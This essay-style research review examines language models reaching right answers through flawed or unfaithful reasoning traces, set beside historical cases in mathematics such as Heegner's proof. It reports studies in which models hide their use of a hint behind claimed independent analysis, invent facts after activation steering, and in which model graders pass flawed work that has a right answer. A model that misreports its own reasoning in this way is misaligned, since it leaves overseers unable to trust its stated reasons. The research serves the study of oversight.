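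*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found that transplanting activations from a single point in a trace into another run could produce correct GSM8K answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), such transplants recovered the answer 17% of the time for one model and 28% for another.

The probe predicted wrong answers fairly well from the first step alone, often before any mistake could have occurred, so it may be partly or entirely recognizing hard problems rather than detecting errors. Yuan and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem. The probe gave wrong traces clearly higher error scores in three standard models. It showed no significant difference in the one reasoning model they tested, though only 14 problems had both kinds of trace.

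### Do the two results conflict?

The measurements are compatible because the two teams changed different things. Phan and colleagues added a direction associated with correcting an error, while Yuan and colleagues subtracted one associated with being wrong. Phan's team also had its main successes on planted errors, while Yuan's team worked with mistakes the models had made themselves.

On ordinary problems, where the two experiments are most alike, the effects were small in both. Phan and colleagues report consistent gains from adding their vector, but their figures show an improvement in only 7 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was under 7 points, or two problems on a 30-problem contest.

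The results conflict with Yuan and colleagues' broader claim that current tools for studying a model's internals can detect reasoning failures but cannot fix them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives further evidence against this claim. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own text, and found that models without a thinking section were much worse at correcting it in their own text. Shifting two models' activations towards the pattern seen when the error was in a user's message led to more corrections, while random shifts of the same size generally made little difference.

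### Ordinary mistakes

Without planted errors, models rarely gave a right answer after a wrong thinking section. Phan and colleagues found this in 1.9% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K, and in at most 0.5% for every other combination of model and problem set.

These percentages are low partly because the models seldom reached a wrong conclusion. A fairer measure counts only the cases where the thinking section's conclusion was wrong. In those cases, the models recovered from at most 11% of their own errors, whereas the R1 models recovered from more than half of the planted errors on GSM8K.

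A likely reason is that planted errors usually fall on problems the model can already solve. The 32-billion-parameter model normally gets about 94% of GSM8K right, so it needs only to redo a sum to recover. When it makes its own mistake, it has often misunderstood something and will probably misunderstand it again. Similarly, Tsui found that models caught only 4% to 11% of their own uncorrected errors, even when Tsui presented them as someone else's.

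Flawed traces may be common despite the low natural rates, because Phan and colleagues checked only the conclusion of the thinking section. A model that cancelled the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 would count as having reasoned correctly. The rates therefore leave out most of the flawed solutions that annotators found in models' ordinary mathematics.

The experiment gives only weak support for tacit reasoning in ordinary use. It shows that a model can abandon a false conclusion without saying so, so an error in the thinking section need not affect the answer. But in the egg example, we need only assume that the model added 3 and 4 without writing it down. When a model answers a hard problem correctly but writes no valid working, we can't infer from this experiment that it has a sound, unwritten argument.

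## How reviewers misjudge proofs: Heegner's paper and a 2026 grading experiment

Someone has to judge a trace's steps to call it flawed, and reviewers sometimes reject a sound argument or accept an invalid one. Number theorists dismissed a largely sound proof by Kurt Heegner for about fifteen years. Language models that grade mathematics often accept invalid reasoning because it ends in the right answer.

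### Heegner and the class number one problem

A whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way. This can fail if we also allow the square root of a negative number. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. With √−1 instead of √−5, factorization stays unique. (For some roots, such as √−3, the system also has to include halves like (1 + √−3)/2.)

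The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails, and it is 1 when factorization is unique. Carl Friedrich Gauss published a conjecture in 1801 about when this happens. In the modern version, which *Gauss' Class Number Problem* sets out, the class number is 1 for only nine square roots: those of −1, −2, −3, −7, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there was at most one more.

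Heegner had worked in electronics for many years and was an outsider among mathematicians. In *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952) he claimed to rule out a tenth case. The roots of −1, −2 and −7 are easy to deal with separately. Any other root with class number 1, he argued, gives a whole-number solution to

y² = 2x(x³ + 1).

This equation has only six such solutions: (0, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 6) and (2, −6). They correspond, in that order, to the roots of −3, −19, −67, −11, −163 and −43, so no solution is left for a tenth case.

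The difficult step was getting from the roots to the equation. Heegner obtained x and y from functions related to those in Heinrich Weber's algebra textbook, and he asserted without proof that they were whole numbers. S. J. Patterson, who reviewed the paper again in 2011, thinks that Heegner regarded such questions as routine, but his readers did not. The first reviewer, Bruno Schoeneberg, wrote in 1954 that he could not understand the proofs in several places.

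Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, says that by 1952 nobody knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done, and he calls the paper's style "amateurish and rather mystical". Over time, people went from complaining that the proof was hard to follow to believing that it was wrong. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls that this belief was reaffirmed at a 1963 conference in Boulder. People commonly said that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. Stark found that the class number proof didn't depend on the conjecture, though Heegner did use it elsewhere in the paper.

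Alan Baker in 1966 and Harold Stark in 1967 published proofs that experts accepted. Stark's proof led to the same equations as Heegner's, though Stark insists the two proofs are different. Heegner had died in 1965. Birch first saw the paper in 1966, after people had told him it was wrong, and he had to read Weber before he could judge it. By the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right.

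In 1969 Stark published a paper on Heegner's theorem whose title put the word "gap" in quotation marks. He, Birch and Max Deuring had each found that they could avoid analyzing Heegner's obscure functions by using an argument about which number systems the quantities belong to. Stark doubted that there had been a gap. If there was one, it was a missing justification that experts could supply, whereas Kempe's proof contained a false step.

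Patterson considers some of the scepticism fair. Heegner was the first to use the full force of Weber's theory to settle an open problem, and the published theory contained mistakes, so readers had reason to hesitate to rely on it. This justified Schoeneberg's verdict that he could not follow the proof, but not the later verdict that it was wrong. Readers may have been lenient with Newton because his conclusion was plausible, but they were not lenient with Heegner, whose conclusion was plausible too. By the mid-1960s Stark had shown that any tenth case would involve a number with more than ten million digits.

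The paper also contained a correct and original method for finding solutions to certain other equations. Because mathematicians had dismissed the paper, they ignored this method until Birch took it up. The method later became an important tool in number theory.

Camille Jordan's reputation suffered in a similar way. His curve theorem says that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Textbooks often say that his proof was invalid and that Oswald Veblen gave the first correct one in 1905. Thomas Hales, who had completed a formal proof of the theorem, read Jordan's proof in order to describe its mistake but found nothing objectionable. In *Jordan's Proof of the Jordan Curve Theorem*, Hales (2007) reports that none of the critics he contacted knew of an actual error.

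Veblen complained that Jordan assumed the theorem for polygons without proof. Hales replies that this case is easy, and that Jordan needed only a weaker fact about whether a ray crosses a polygon an odd or even number of times. But Guggenheimer holds that Jordan did not prove the theorem, because he accepted the polygon case as obvious.

### Flawed solutions with right answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models notice bad reasoning when the answer is right. They created 1,001 flawed solutions by introducing one of four flaws into correct solutions to school and competition problems while keeping the answer the same.

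| Planted flaw | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question no longer says how many pupils are in the class, but the solution starts from 24 | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | The solution uses a total of 22 hours before working it out | 259 |
| Missing step | The solution goes from 40 miles remaining to 25 miles between stops without subtracting 15 | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Jeff must have 20 trucks because 20 is the number that the conditions require | 256 |

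Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. A grader was right if it gave 3 to a sound solution or less than 3 to a flawed one. As controls, the same graders also solved the original problems, marked sound solutions that reached right answers, and marked flawed solutions that reached wrong answers. These controls matter because a grader that rejected everything would catch every flaw.

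| | Solving problems | Grading sound solutions, right answers | Grading flawed solutions, wrong answers | Grading flawed solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 25.2–83.4% |
| 195 people | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 scored lowest at grading flawed solutions with right answers, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, at least 43 points below its score for solving problems. The gap for people was only 6 points. People also spent less time grading solutions than solving problems, whereas models wrote more when grading these flawed solutions than when solving.

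The comparison between people and models is not quite fair. People saw only problems based on GSM8K, the primary-school set, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People also rejected sound solutions more often than the models did, and a stricter grader catches more flaws. The best models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than people on both sound and flawed solutions with right answers.

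The graders might have rejected so many wrong solutions simply because they recognized the style of the model that had written them. To test this, Sun and colleagues produced 240 new wrong solutions that imitated the style of the originals, and five models still rejected between 89% and 99.6% of them.

### Evidence that the right answer influences the grade

The researchers first had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sort the graders' traces by how the graders approached the task and treated the flaw. Graders often solved the problem themselves, checked that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. The excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

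GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave full marks to the circular solution about Jeff, who has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student had not written. This was generous but not absurd, because the student had written that 20 plus twice 20 makes 60.

Haiku's labels matched human labels on only about three quarters of a sample of 100 traces. For some models, the researchers had only summaries to label. A grader's trace may also be as unfaithful as any other, so the excuses don't establish what caused the grade.

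The researchers next trained a probe on GPT-oss-20B's internal activations to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. They used only solutions that the model had graded correctly, and the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of this kind. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, it was right less than half the time. While the model graded those solutions, the probe's estimated probability that they were valid rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8.

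This result is weaker than it looks because the model's grade always matched the truth in the training examples, so the probe may have learned to predict the grade instead of the solution's validity. Such a probe would be wrong about flawed solutions that the model accepted. A second probe, trained with some of those solutions included, still did little better than chance on them. That is better evidence that the model did not clearly represent the flaw, at least in a form that a simple probe can detect.

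In the third test, the researchers changed the model's representation of the answer. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies with the answer increased by 1. They recorded the model's activations at the wrong answer, then inserted them while the model processed the original solution. The text still contained the right answer, but the model had the internal signal of a wrong one. This changed the verdict from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

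The intervention shows that the answer affects the grade. But a good grader should also reject a solution with a wrong answer, so a changed verdict alone doesn't show that the right answer had led the grader to overlook the planted flaw. The graders' traces are stronger evidence, because they contained fewer excuses and more outright rejections after the intervention, though some of those rejections may have been responses to the apparently wrong answer.

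### Is it reasonable to fill in a missing step?

One could argue that the models were only reading charitably. De Toffoli's definition of a proof allows small errors that any expert could fix, and Heegner's reviewers went wrong partly because they did not supply steps he thought routine. On this view, a grader should not penalize a pupil for leaving out 40 − 15 = 25.

In that example, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution computes the 40 miles remaining after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between stops. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks, as many teachers would, on the grounds that the student must have "internally used" the 15 miles.

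The instructions told graders to deduct marks for logical leaps. They included worked examples of shuffled steps and missing premises, but none of a missing step. People scored close to chance on missing steps too, so it is reasonable to give these cases less weight as evidence of bad grading.

Some models made many errors that missing steps can't explain. GPT-5 accepted 48.4% of the 1,001 flawed solutions, or about 484. Even if these included all 228 with a missing step, it also accepted about 256 of the other 773, or 33%. The same calculation gives at least 30% for DeepSeek-R1 and 67% for o1. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each accepted fewer than 228 flawed solutions, so missing steps could account for all their mistakes.

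A grader can also read a shuffled solution charitably, because it contains all the right statements and a reader can put them in order. But the instructions included an example of such a solution with a mark of 1, so a grader that gave 3 was not following them. Missing premises are the hardest to excuse. If the question doesn't say how many pupils are in the class, even a charitable reader can't justify starting from 24.

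A grader can reasonably fill in a missing step to test whether an argument can be repaired. Doing so is misleading when the grader is judging whether the author's own argument was sound, because the grader may be supplying what the author lacked. The subtraction R1 supplied showed that Henry's problem has a solution, but very little about whether the student had found it.

Models trained to score each step of a solution have the same weakness. One, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 68% of those with right answers. It caught only 49% of missing steps. Developers often create the training labels for such models automatically, by having a model continue from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that strong models fix the flaws as they continue, so bad steps get good labels.

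### Graders who know the answer

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, avoided the problem of missing steps by counting only false claims as errors. They also used models' own mistakes instead of planted ones. Three models wrote 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With help from physicists and other models, the researchers found that 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but also an error.

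Eight models then graded the solutions, both with and without seeing the correct answer. Seeing the answer seemed to help a lot, as the graders' balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed.

Almost all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the graders flagged 30 percentage points more of them. They flagged 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, although with so few cases this could be chance. The instructions had warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. A program that only compared answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on these solutions, better than the graders' average, even though it would miss the errors in all 24.

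The researchers then gave seven of the graders solutions with wrong answers and presented those answers as correct. The share of these solutions that the graders flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Fable 5, the best grader without an answer, went from flagging 83% to 19%.

This is hard to explain as charity. In 177 solutions, a grader that wasn't given an answer identified the first false step exactly. The same grader passed 98 of those solutions as free of errors when told that their wrong answers were correct, but only 2 when given the true answers.

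False answers also made graders reject sound work. When the researchers presented another model's wrong answer as correct for 50 sound solutions, the rate of flagging rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader claimed to have found an error in a step before the conclusion.

A grader can reasonably take some account of the answer. All 83 solutions with wrong answers contained an error, compared with 24 of the 154 with right answers, so a right answer does make an error less likely. But a false step is still false when the answer is right, so a grader asked to check the steps should not judge them differently because of the answer. False reference answers also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the reference answers to 16 of them wrong or physically defective.

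Most of the 24 errors did little damage. Eight were in abandoned or corrected lines of thought, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips that did not affect the requested answer. Only two undermined the argument, and in both the model reached the right answer by luck. One of these questions asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, when the actual cause is the mass the mute adds.

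The other question asked how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both lie below 14 and its count was correct. If the limit had been between those two numbers, the mistake would have made the count wrong.

People also struggle to locate errors in such solutions. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 errors in solutions with right answers, so the finding about those errors is tentative. The result of the experiment with false answers is firmer because it compares grades for the same solutions.

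### Pupils' right answers

Graders of schoolwork face the same problem with unaltered arguments. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 explanations that pupils had written for answers to 15 mathematics questions. Expert raters had found 343 with a right answer but flawed reasoning.

One question was (−8) − (−5). A pupil might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The answer is correct, but *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a follow-up paper, shows that the same rule gives −3 instead of 3 for (−5) − (−8). This question produced 138 of the 343 cases. Another 107 came from A/10 = 9/15, where some pupils could get the correct A = 6 by noticing that 9 − 3 = 6. Together, these two questions account for 71% of the cases. The question 2y = 24 produced almost none, because common mistakes about equations don't give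 y = 12.

A small model the researchers trained for the task caught only 57% of the 61 such explanations in a test set. Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% without special training. Two Llama models caught about as many as Gemini, but they accepted only 68% and 55% of sound explanations, compared with Gemini's 94%. Imran and Bulathwela estimate that even Gemini would raise roughly four false alarms for every flawed explanation it caught, because fewer than 2% of pupils' responses combine a right answer with flawed reasoning.

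## What the cases have in common and how to tell the explanations apart

In most of these cases, reading the trace is enough to find a flaw but not to explain why the answer is right. The deciding evidence usually came from outside the flawed passage, such as a separate calculation, a counterexample or an experiment on the model.

| Case | What produced the answer | What the trace contributed | What evidence decides | What remains unknown |
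|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's dice | Probably his count of the throws | The count proves the answer; the explanation adds nothing | His first letter already mentions a computation | Whether he thought of the explanation first |
| Euler's sum | An unproved product for the sine | It led him to the formula | The formula matched his decimals | How long he believed it before checking |
| Kempe's theorem | His false argument, as far as we know | Most of it survives in later proofs | Heawood's map of 25 regions | Why he first expected four colours to be enough |
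| Heegner's theorem | A largely sound proof | Nearly everything | Birch and Stark reread the paper | Whether he had justified the steps he left out |
| Claude's 36 + 59 | An estimate combined with a last-digit rule | Nothing, since it came after the answer | Altering internal features changed the answer | What the untraced part of the model did |
| Mazes with swapped traces | Some reliable way of finding routes | Nothing about the maze, though writing it helped | High success rates without one valid trace | What the method was |
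| The reflected point S₀ | Probably the mislabelled steps | Everything | The steps lead exactly to the answer | Whether the model would repeat the error |
| Miracle Steps | Recall or an unwritten calculation | Apparently nothing | The model can often answer without working | Which of the two it was |
| Janet's eggs | Probably a second calculation | The facts of the problem and a false total | The sum appears in the answer section | Whether the model ever detected the planted error |

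### How models differ from mathematicians

Euler can't have remembered that the sum was π²/6, because nobody had found it before. But when a model solves a well-known competition problem, the solution may have appeared many times in its training data.

Euler's check was also independent, because he calculated his decimals without using the doubtful product. A second model is a weaker check on the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some overlap is unsurprising because one wrong option is often more tempting, but the more accurate models' errors overlapped more.

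Voting doesn't remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. A proof assistant, or a program that tries every case, is closer to the kind of check Euler had.

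Mathematicians and models also have different incentives to argue well. Mathematicians publish their arguments for others to read, and a referee can reject a bad proof even if the theorem is true. A model trained with an outcome reward gets the same reward for a right answer whether the argument above it is good or bad.

But models are much easier to experiment on. Nobody can test how Newton would have answered a different dice problem in 1693, but researchers can restart a model from the same point as often as they like, change one number, delete its trace or alter its activations.

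### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Sound unwritten reasoning | Recall | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the problem so that its answer changes | Usually right | Often the old answer | Usually wrong |
| Ask the same question many times | Mostly the right answer | Mostly the right answer | Guesses vary, but a bad rule repeats |
| Remove the trace | Still right if the calculation is short | Still right | Guesses stay at chance, but a bad rule may still work |
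| Ask for a repair | Often succeeds | Succeeds if the model also remembers a proof | Usually fails |
| Probe the internal states | Intermediate results, then the answer | The answer without intermediate results | No sign of a sound method |

A lucky correct answer can come from a blind guess or from a bad rule that happens to work on that problem. A pupil who guesses the value of 16/64 will give different answers on different tries, but one who cancels the 6s will say 1/4 every time.

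### Changing the problem

A variant test changes a problem so that the flawed step, or a remembered answer, would give a wrong result. In the problem about S₀, for example, applying the process eight times instead of six would expose the mislabelled steps.

The simplest variants change the numbers in a problem. *GeoLaux* (2025) did this to 159 geometry problems. The models' accuracy did not change significantly, and they almost never gave the answers to the original problems. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), by contrast, the best of 11 models were almost perfect on familiar logic puzzles but did much worse on altered versions.

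The geometry result is good evidence against remembered answers but not remembered methods, because the same method still works when only the numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two variants of each of 279 competition problems, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it doesn't.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, they present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle now has to go second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in only 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the failed attempts, it treated the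 new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the simple variants and 78% of the hard ones. The hard variants also need more advanced mathematics, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model relied on memory. When the researchers inspected 20 of the model's errors, they attributed about 40% to memorization.

A model can also fail a variant because its method is fragile. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), changing a character's name or writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5" changed three models' answers on 29% to 45% of problems. A variant test therefore needs a control in which the wording changes but the correct answer does not.

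Success on a variant also doesn't show how a model answered the original problem, since it may have recalled that answer and then worked out the variant properly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, reduced this problem by removing the trace. They took primary-school problems that a model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each. A 32-billion-parameter model working in English gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the changed problems. When the researchers only reworded the problems, the model still solved 81% of them.

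Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalculated. The results on reworded problems support this, but the results on problems with changed numbers are weaker evidence, because the researchers counted how often the models repeated the old answer, not how often they got the new one right. A model that guessed would also have avoided the old answer. On the other hand, about 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged, so the 32% figure overstates recall.

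When only one reason for an answer is correct, we can check whether the trace includes it. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models could tell if statements followed from a set of facts and rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly judged 91 statements unprovable, but only 11% of the traces for those answers identified the missing fact. It also wrongly claimed that 97 of 100 provable statements lacked support. It seems to have answered "not provable" to almost everything.

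### Asking again

Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals blind guessing, but it doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from recall or the use of a bad rule. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets. Agreement was a better sign of correctness on AIME problems, probably because guesses rarely match when there are 1,000 possible answers.

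The attempts also need to be independent. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that one model's errors on different questions became linked when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but found no detectable link when the answers were drawn separately.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes a flawed trace but correctly answers a problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess would be right once in 1,000 tries. If sound reasoning and recall would each succeed 90% of the time, the right answer favours either of them over guessing by 900 to 1. It doesn't help distinguish reasoning from recall, because it is equally likely under both.

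We therefore pose ten changed problems, on which sound reasoning would succeed 90% of the time and recall would succeed 10% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each wrong answer divides them by 9. If the model gets eight right and two wrong, the result favours reasoning by 9⁸/9² = 9⁶, or about 531,000 to 1. Someone who had thought recall was 1,000 times more likely should now think reasoning is about 531 times more likely.

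This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows what happens to it when we change one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Odds for reasoning over recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 531,441 to 1 |
| The problems form five pairs, and the model always gets both or neither of a pair right | 729 to 1 |
| There is a 1% chance that the changed problems were also in the training text | About 100 to 1 |
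| Two of the eight "right" answers match errors in the answer key | 81 to 1 |
| The changed problems are near-copies, on which recall would succeed 80% of the time | About 1 to 1.6 |

The results might come in pairs if two problems depend on the same lemma or are easy to misread in the same way. We would then have only five independent results, four right and one wrong, which gives 9³ = 729.

The answer key could contain the model's own errors if another model wrote it. The true score would then be six right and four wrong, which gives 9² = 81.

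If the changed problems were in the training text, recall would solve them as often as reasoning would. If there is a 1% chance that they were, success on them can favor reasoning over recall by at most 100 to 1, no matter how many problems we add from the same source.

Near-copies weaken the test most. If reasoning would solve 90% of them and a remembered method 80%, each right answer multiplies the odds of reasoning over recall by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, while each wrong answer halves them. Eight right answers and two wrong ones would then slightly favour recall.

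### Removing or replacing the trace

Removing a trace tests whether the model needs it, while replacing it with a false one tests whether false reasoning can change the model's answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) ran both tests on five small models and four two-option tasks. Removing the trace and putting an ellipsis in its place changed at most 20% of the correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

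Inserting a trace with a mistake that implied the opposite answer gave different results. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, more than half of each model's answers changed, even though the models were on average hardly more accurate with a trace than without one. So even if a model follows a false trace, it may not have needed a correct trace to reach the right answer.

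If the model's answer stays the same when the trace is removed, it may come from recall, from a calculation short enough to do internally, or from a bad rule that the model applies without writing it down. If the answer changes, the model needed something in the trace, though perhaps only a single intermediate number.

### Asking for a repair

Someone who reached an answer by sound reasoning should often be able to fix a bad write-up, but Kempe could not repair his proof. A successful repair, however, doesn't prove that the original reasoning was sound, because the repairer may have found a new argument. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) reports that automated provers used to correct flawed proofs produced independent new proofs instead.

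Failures are also ambiguous. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a model had to restore two missing proofs in a file for a proof assistant. All four attempts at one of them failed. When the researchers supplied a particular identity, the model completed both proofs on the first try, in about a minute and a half each. Two of the failed attempts had already stated that identity exactly, so lacking it can't explain all four failures.

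### Probes

A probe can detect information that is missing from the trace, but the result depends on where in the trace researchers take the activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a probe applied at the end of a trace may detect information copied from the trace. If that probe's output matches the stated reason, the match doesn't show that the reason was in the activations before the model wrote it.

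Even in the middle of a trace, a probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which the model considers several named candidates. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model would mention next and another to predict its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance. A probe for the final answer was also near chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but 86% accurate one token before.

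This doesn't overturn the finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often settle on answers to easy questions early. Han and colleagues used a different kind of probe on Qwen3-8B with similar general-knowledge questions, and they could predict the final answer much better than they could predict the next mention. They could not tell whether the model, the task or the probe made the difference.

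Transplanting activations tests whether the information can affect an answer, but this test can also mislead. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, researchers transplanted activations from a trace into a run in which the model had to answer directly. For more than 99% of problems, at least one transplant led to the right answer. But they tried nearly every position in the trace at about half the model's layers, which meant more than 1,500 attempts for a 100-token trace. When they replaced the activations in successful transplants with random numbers of the same overall size, 21% still led to the right answer. Transplants from verbs and names succeeded more often than those from numbers, and they often made the model write out its reasoning. The activations may therefore have prompted a new solution instead of carrying the answer.

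### Why rationalization needs evidence about process

No accuracy score can show that a trace is a post-hoc rationalization. Two models could write the same traces and score identically on every variant, even if one gets its answers from the written steps and the other works them out internally and then writes steps to fit.

To tell the explanations apart, we need to know whether the answer came before the argument and whether changing one changes the other. Historians can sometimes use dated letters to establish which came first, as with Newton. For models, Cox and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before the trace began. On most tasks, given one question the model would answer "yes" and one it would answer "no", the probes correctly identified which was which more than 90% of the time. They did worse on logical deduction, where the trace improved accuracy most.

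The researchers also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote, to test whether the early answer affects what follows. The models often changed their answers and sometimes invented facts to support the new ones. To justify calling a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi plausible, one model wrote that he is a basketball player. In other cases the stated facts were true but the new answer did not follow from them.

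This is much stronger evidence of rationalization than a right answer with a bad argument. However, the researchers kept intervening while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly. The method also largely failed to change the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

### Results that depend on the judge

All these tests depend on correctly identifying which traces are flawed or unfaithful, and researchers often leave that to another model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examined the measure that Wen and colleagues used to argue that outcome rewards encourage correct reasoning. The measure counts a correct answer only if a model judge approves the steps. When the researchers planted errors in the steps, the judges accepted almost as many solutions as before. Two of the judges rejected many solutions when only the final answer was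 wrong, but accepted more when the steps consistently led to that wrong answer. They were mostly checking whether the trace and the answer agreed, which weakens Wen and colleagues' evidence.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, March 2026) reports that faithfulness is just as sensitive to the method of measurement. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and Young had three classifiers judge whether each of those traces acknowledged the hint.

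| Classifier | Traces judged faithful |
|---|---|
| A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a vote by three models on the remaining traces | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The differences were much larger for some hints. When the hint was an opinion the model might defer to, the search with the vote classified 97.3% of traces as faithful, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search with the vote but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

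Many of the disagreements involve traces that mention the professor's answer but then attribute the same answer to independent analysis. The text search counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason. These models had changed their answers after seeing the hint, so Sonnet's criterion is better if faithfulness means describing the process that produced the answer.

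Young does not claim that any of the three classifiers is correct, and had no human labels to check them against. All three take only the text as input, so they can detect whether the hint's use is stated in a trace, but not whether the model used it. In this study, the evidence that the model used the hint comes from running each question without it.

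## What an overseer should do under each explanation

When a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s, the teacher can accept the correct answer but give no marks for the invalid working. Before deciding whether the pupil can simplify fractions, she can set 12/24, where cancelling the 2s gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

An overseer is a person or system that decides whether to trust, reward or correct another's work. A model's overseer has to decide whether to use its answer, whether to reward its reasoning, and what ability to attribute to it.

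In an example from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right, but the model should have used 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is actually 16. So the 12 probably didn't come from the multiplication the model wrote down.

### The three decisions

If the overseer can check the answer without the trace, it is easy to decide whether to use it. Here 12/80 = 0.15, so 12 is right however the model reached it. Without such a check, the overseer has to judge how reliable the process was, and that depends on which explanation is correct.

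If the trace is a rationalization, the model already had the answer 12 and wrote the multiplication to justify it. Correcting 0.2 to 0.15 would improve the written work but might not change how the model gets its answers, so the overseer should test that process, for example by changing the question or removing the trace. A rationalization may still be worth rewarding as an argument if it is valid. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 by carrying was a good proof that the sum is 95, but it deserved no credit as a description of how Claude had added.

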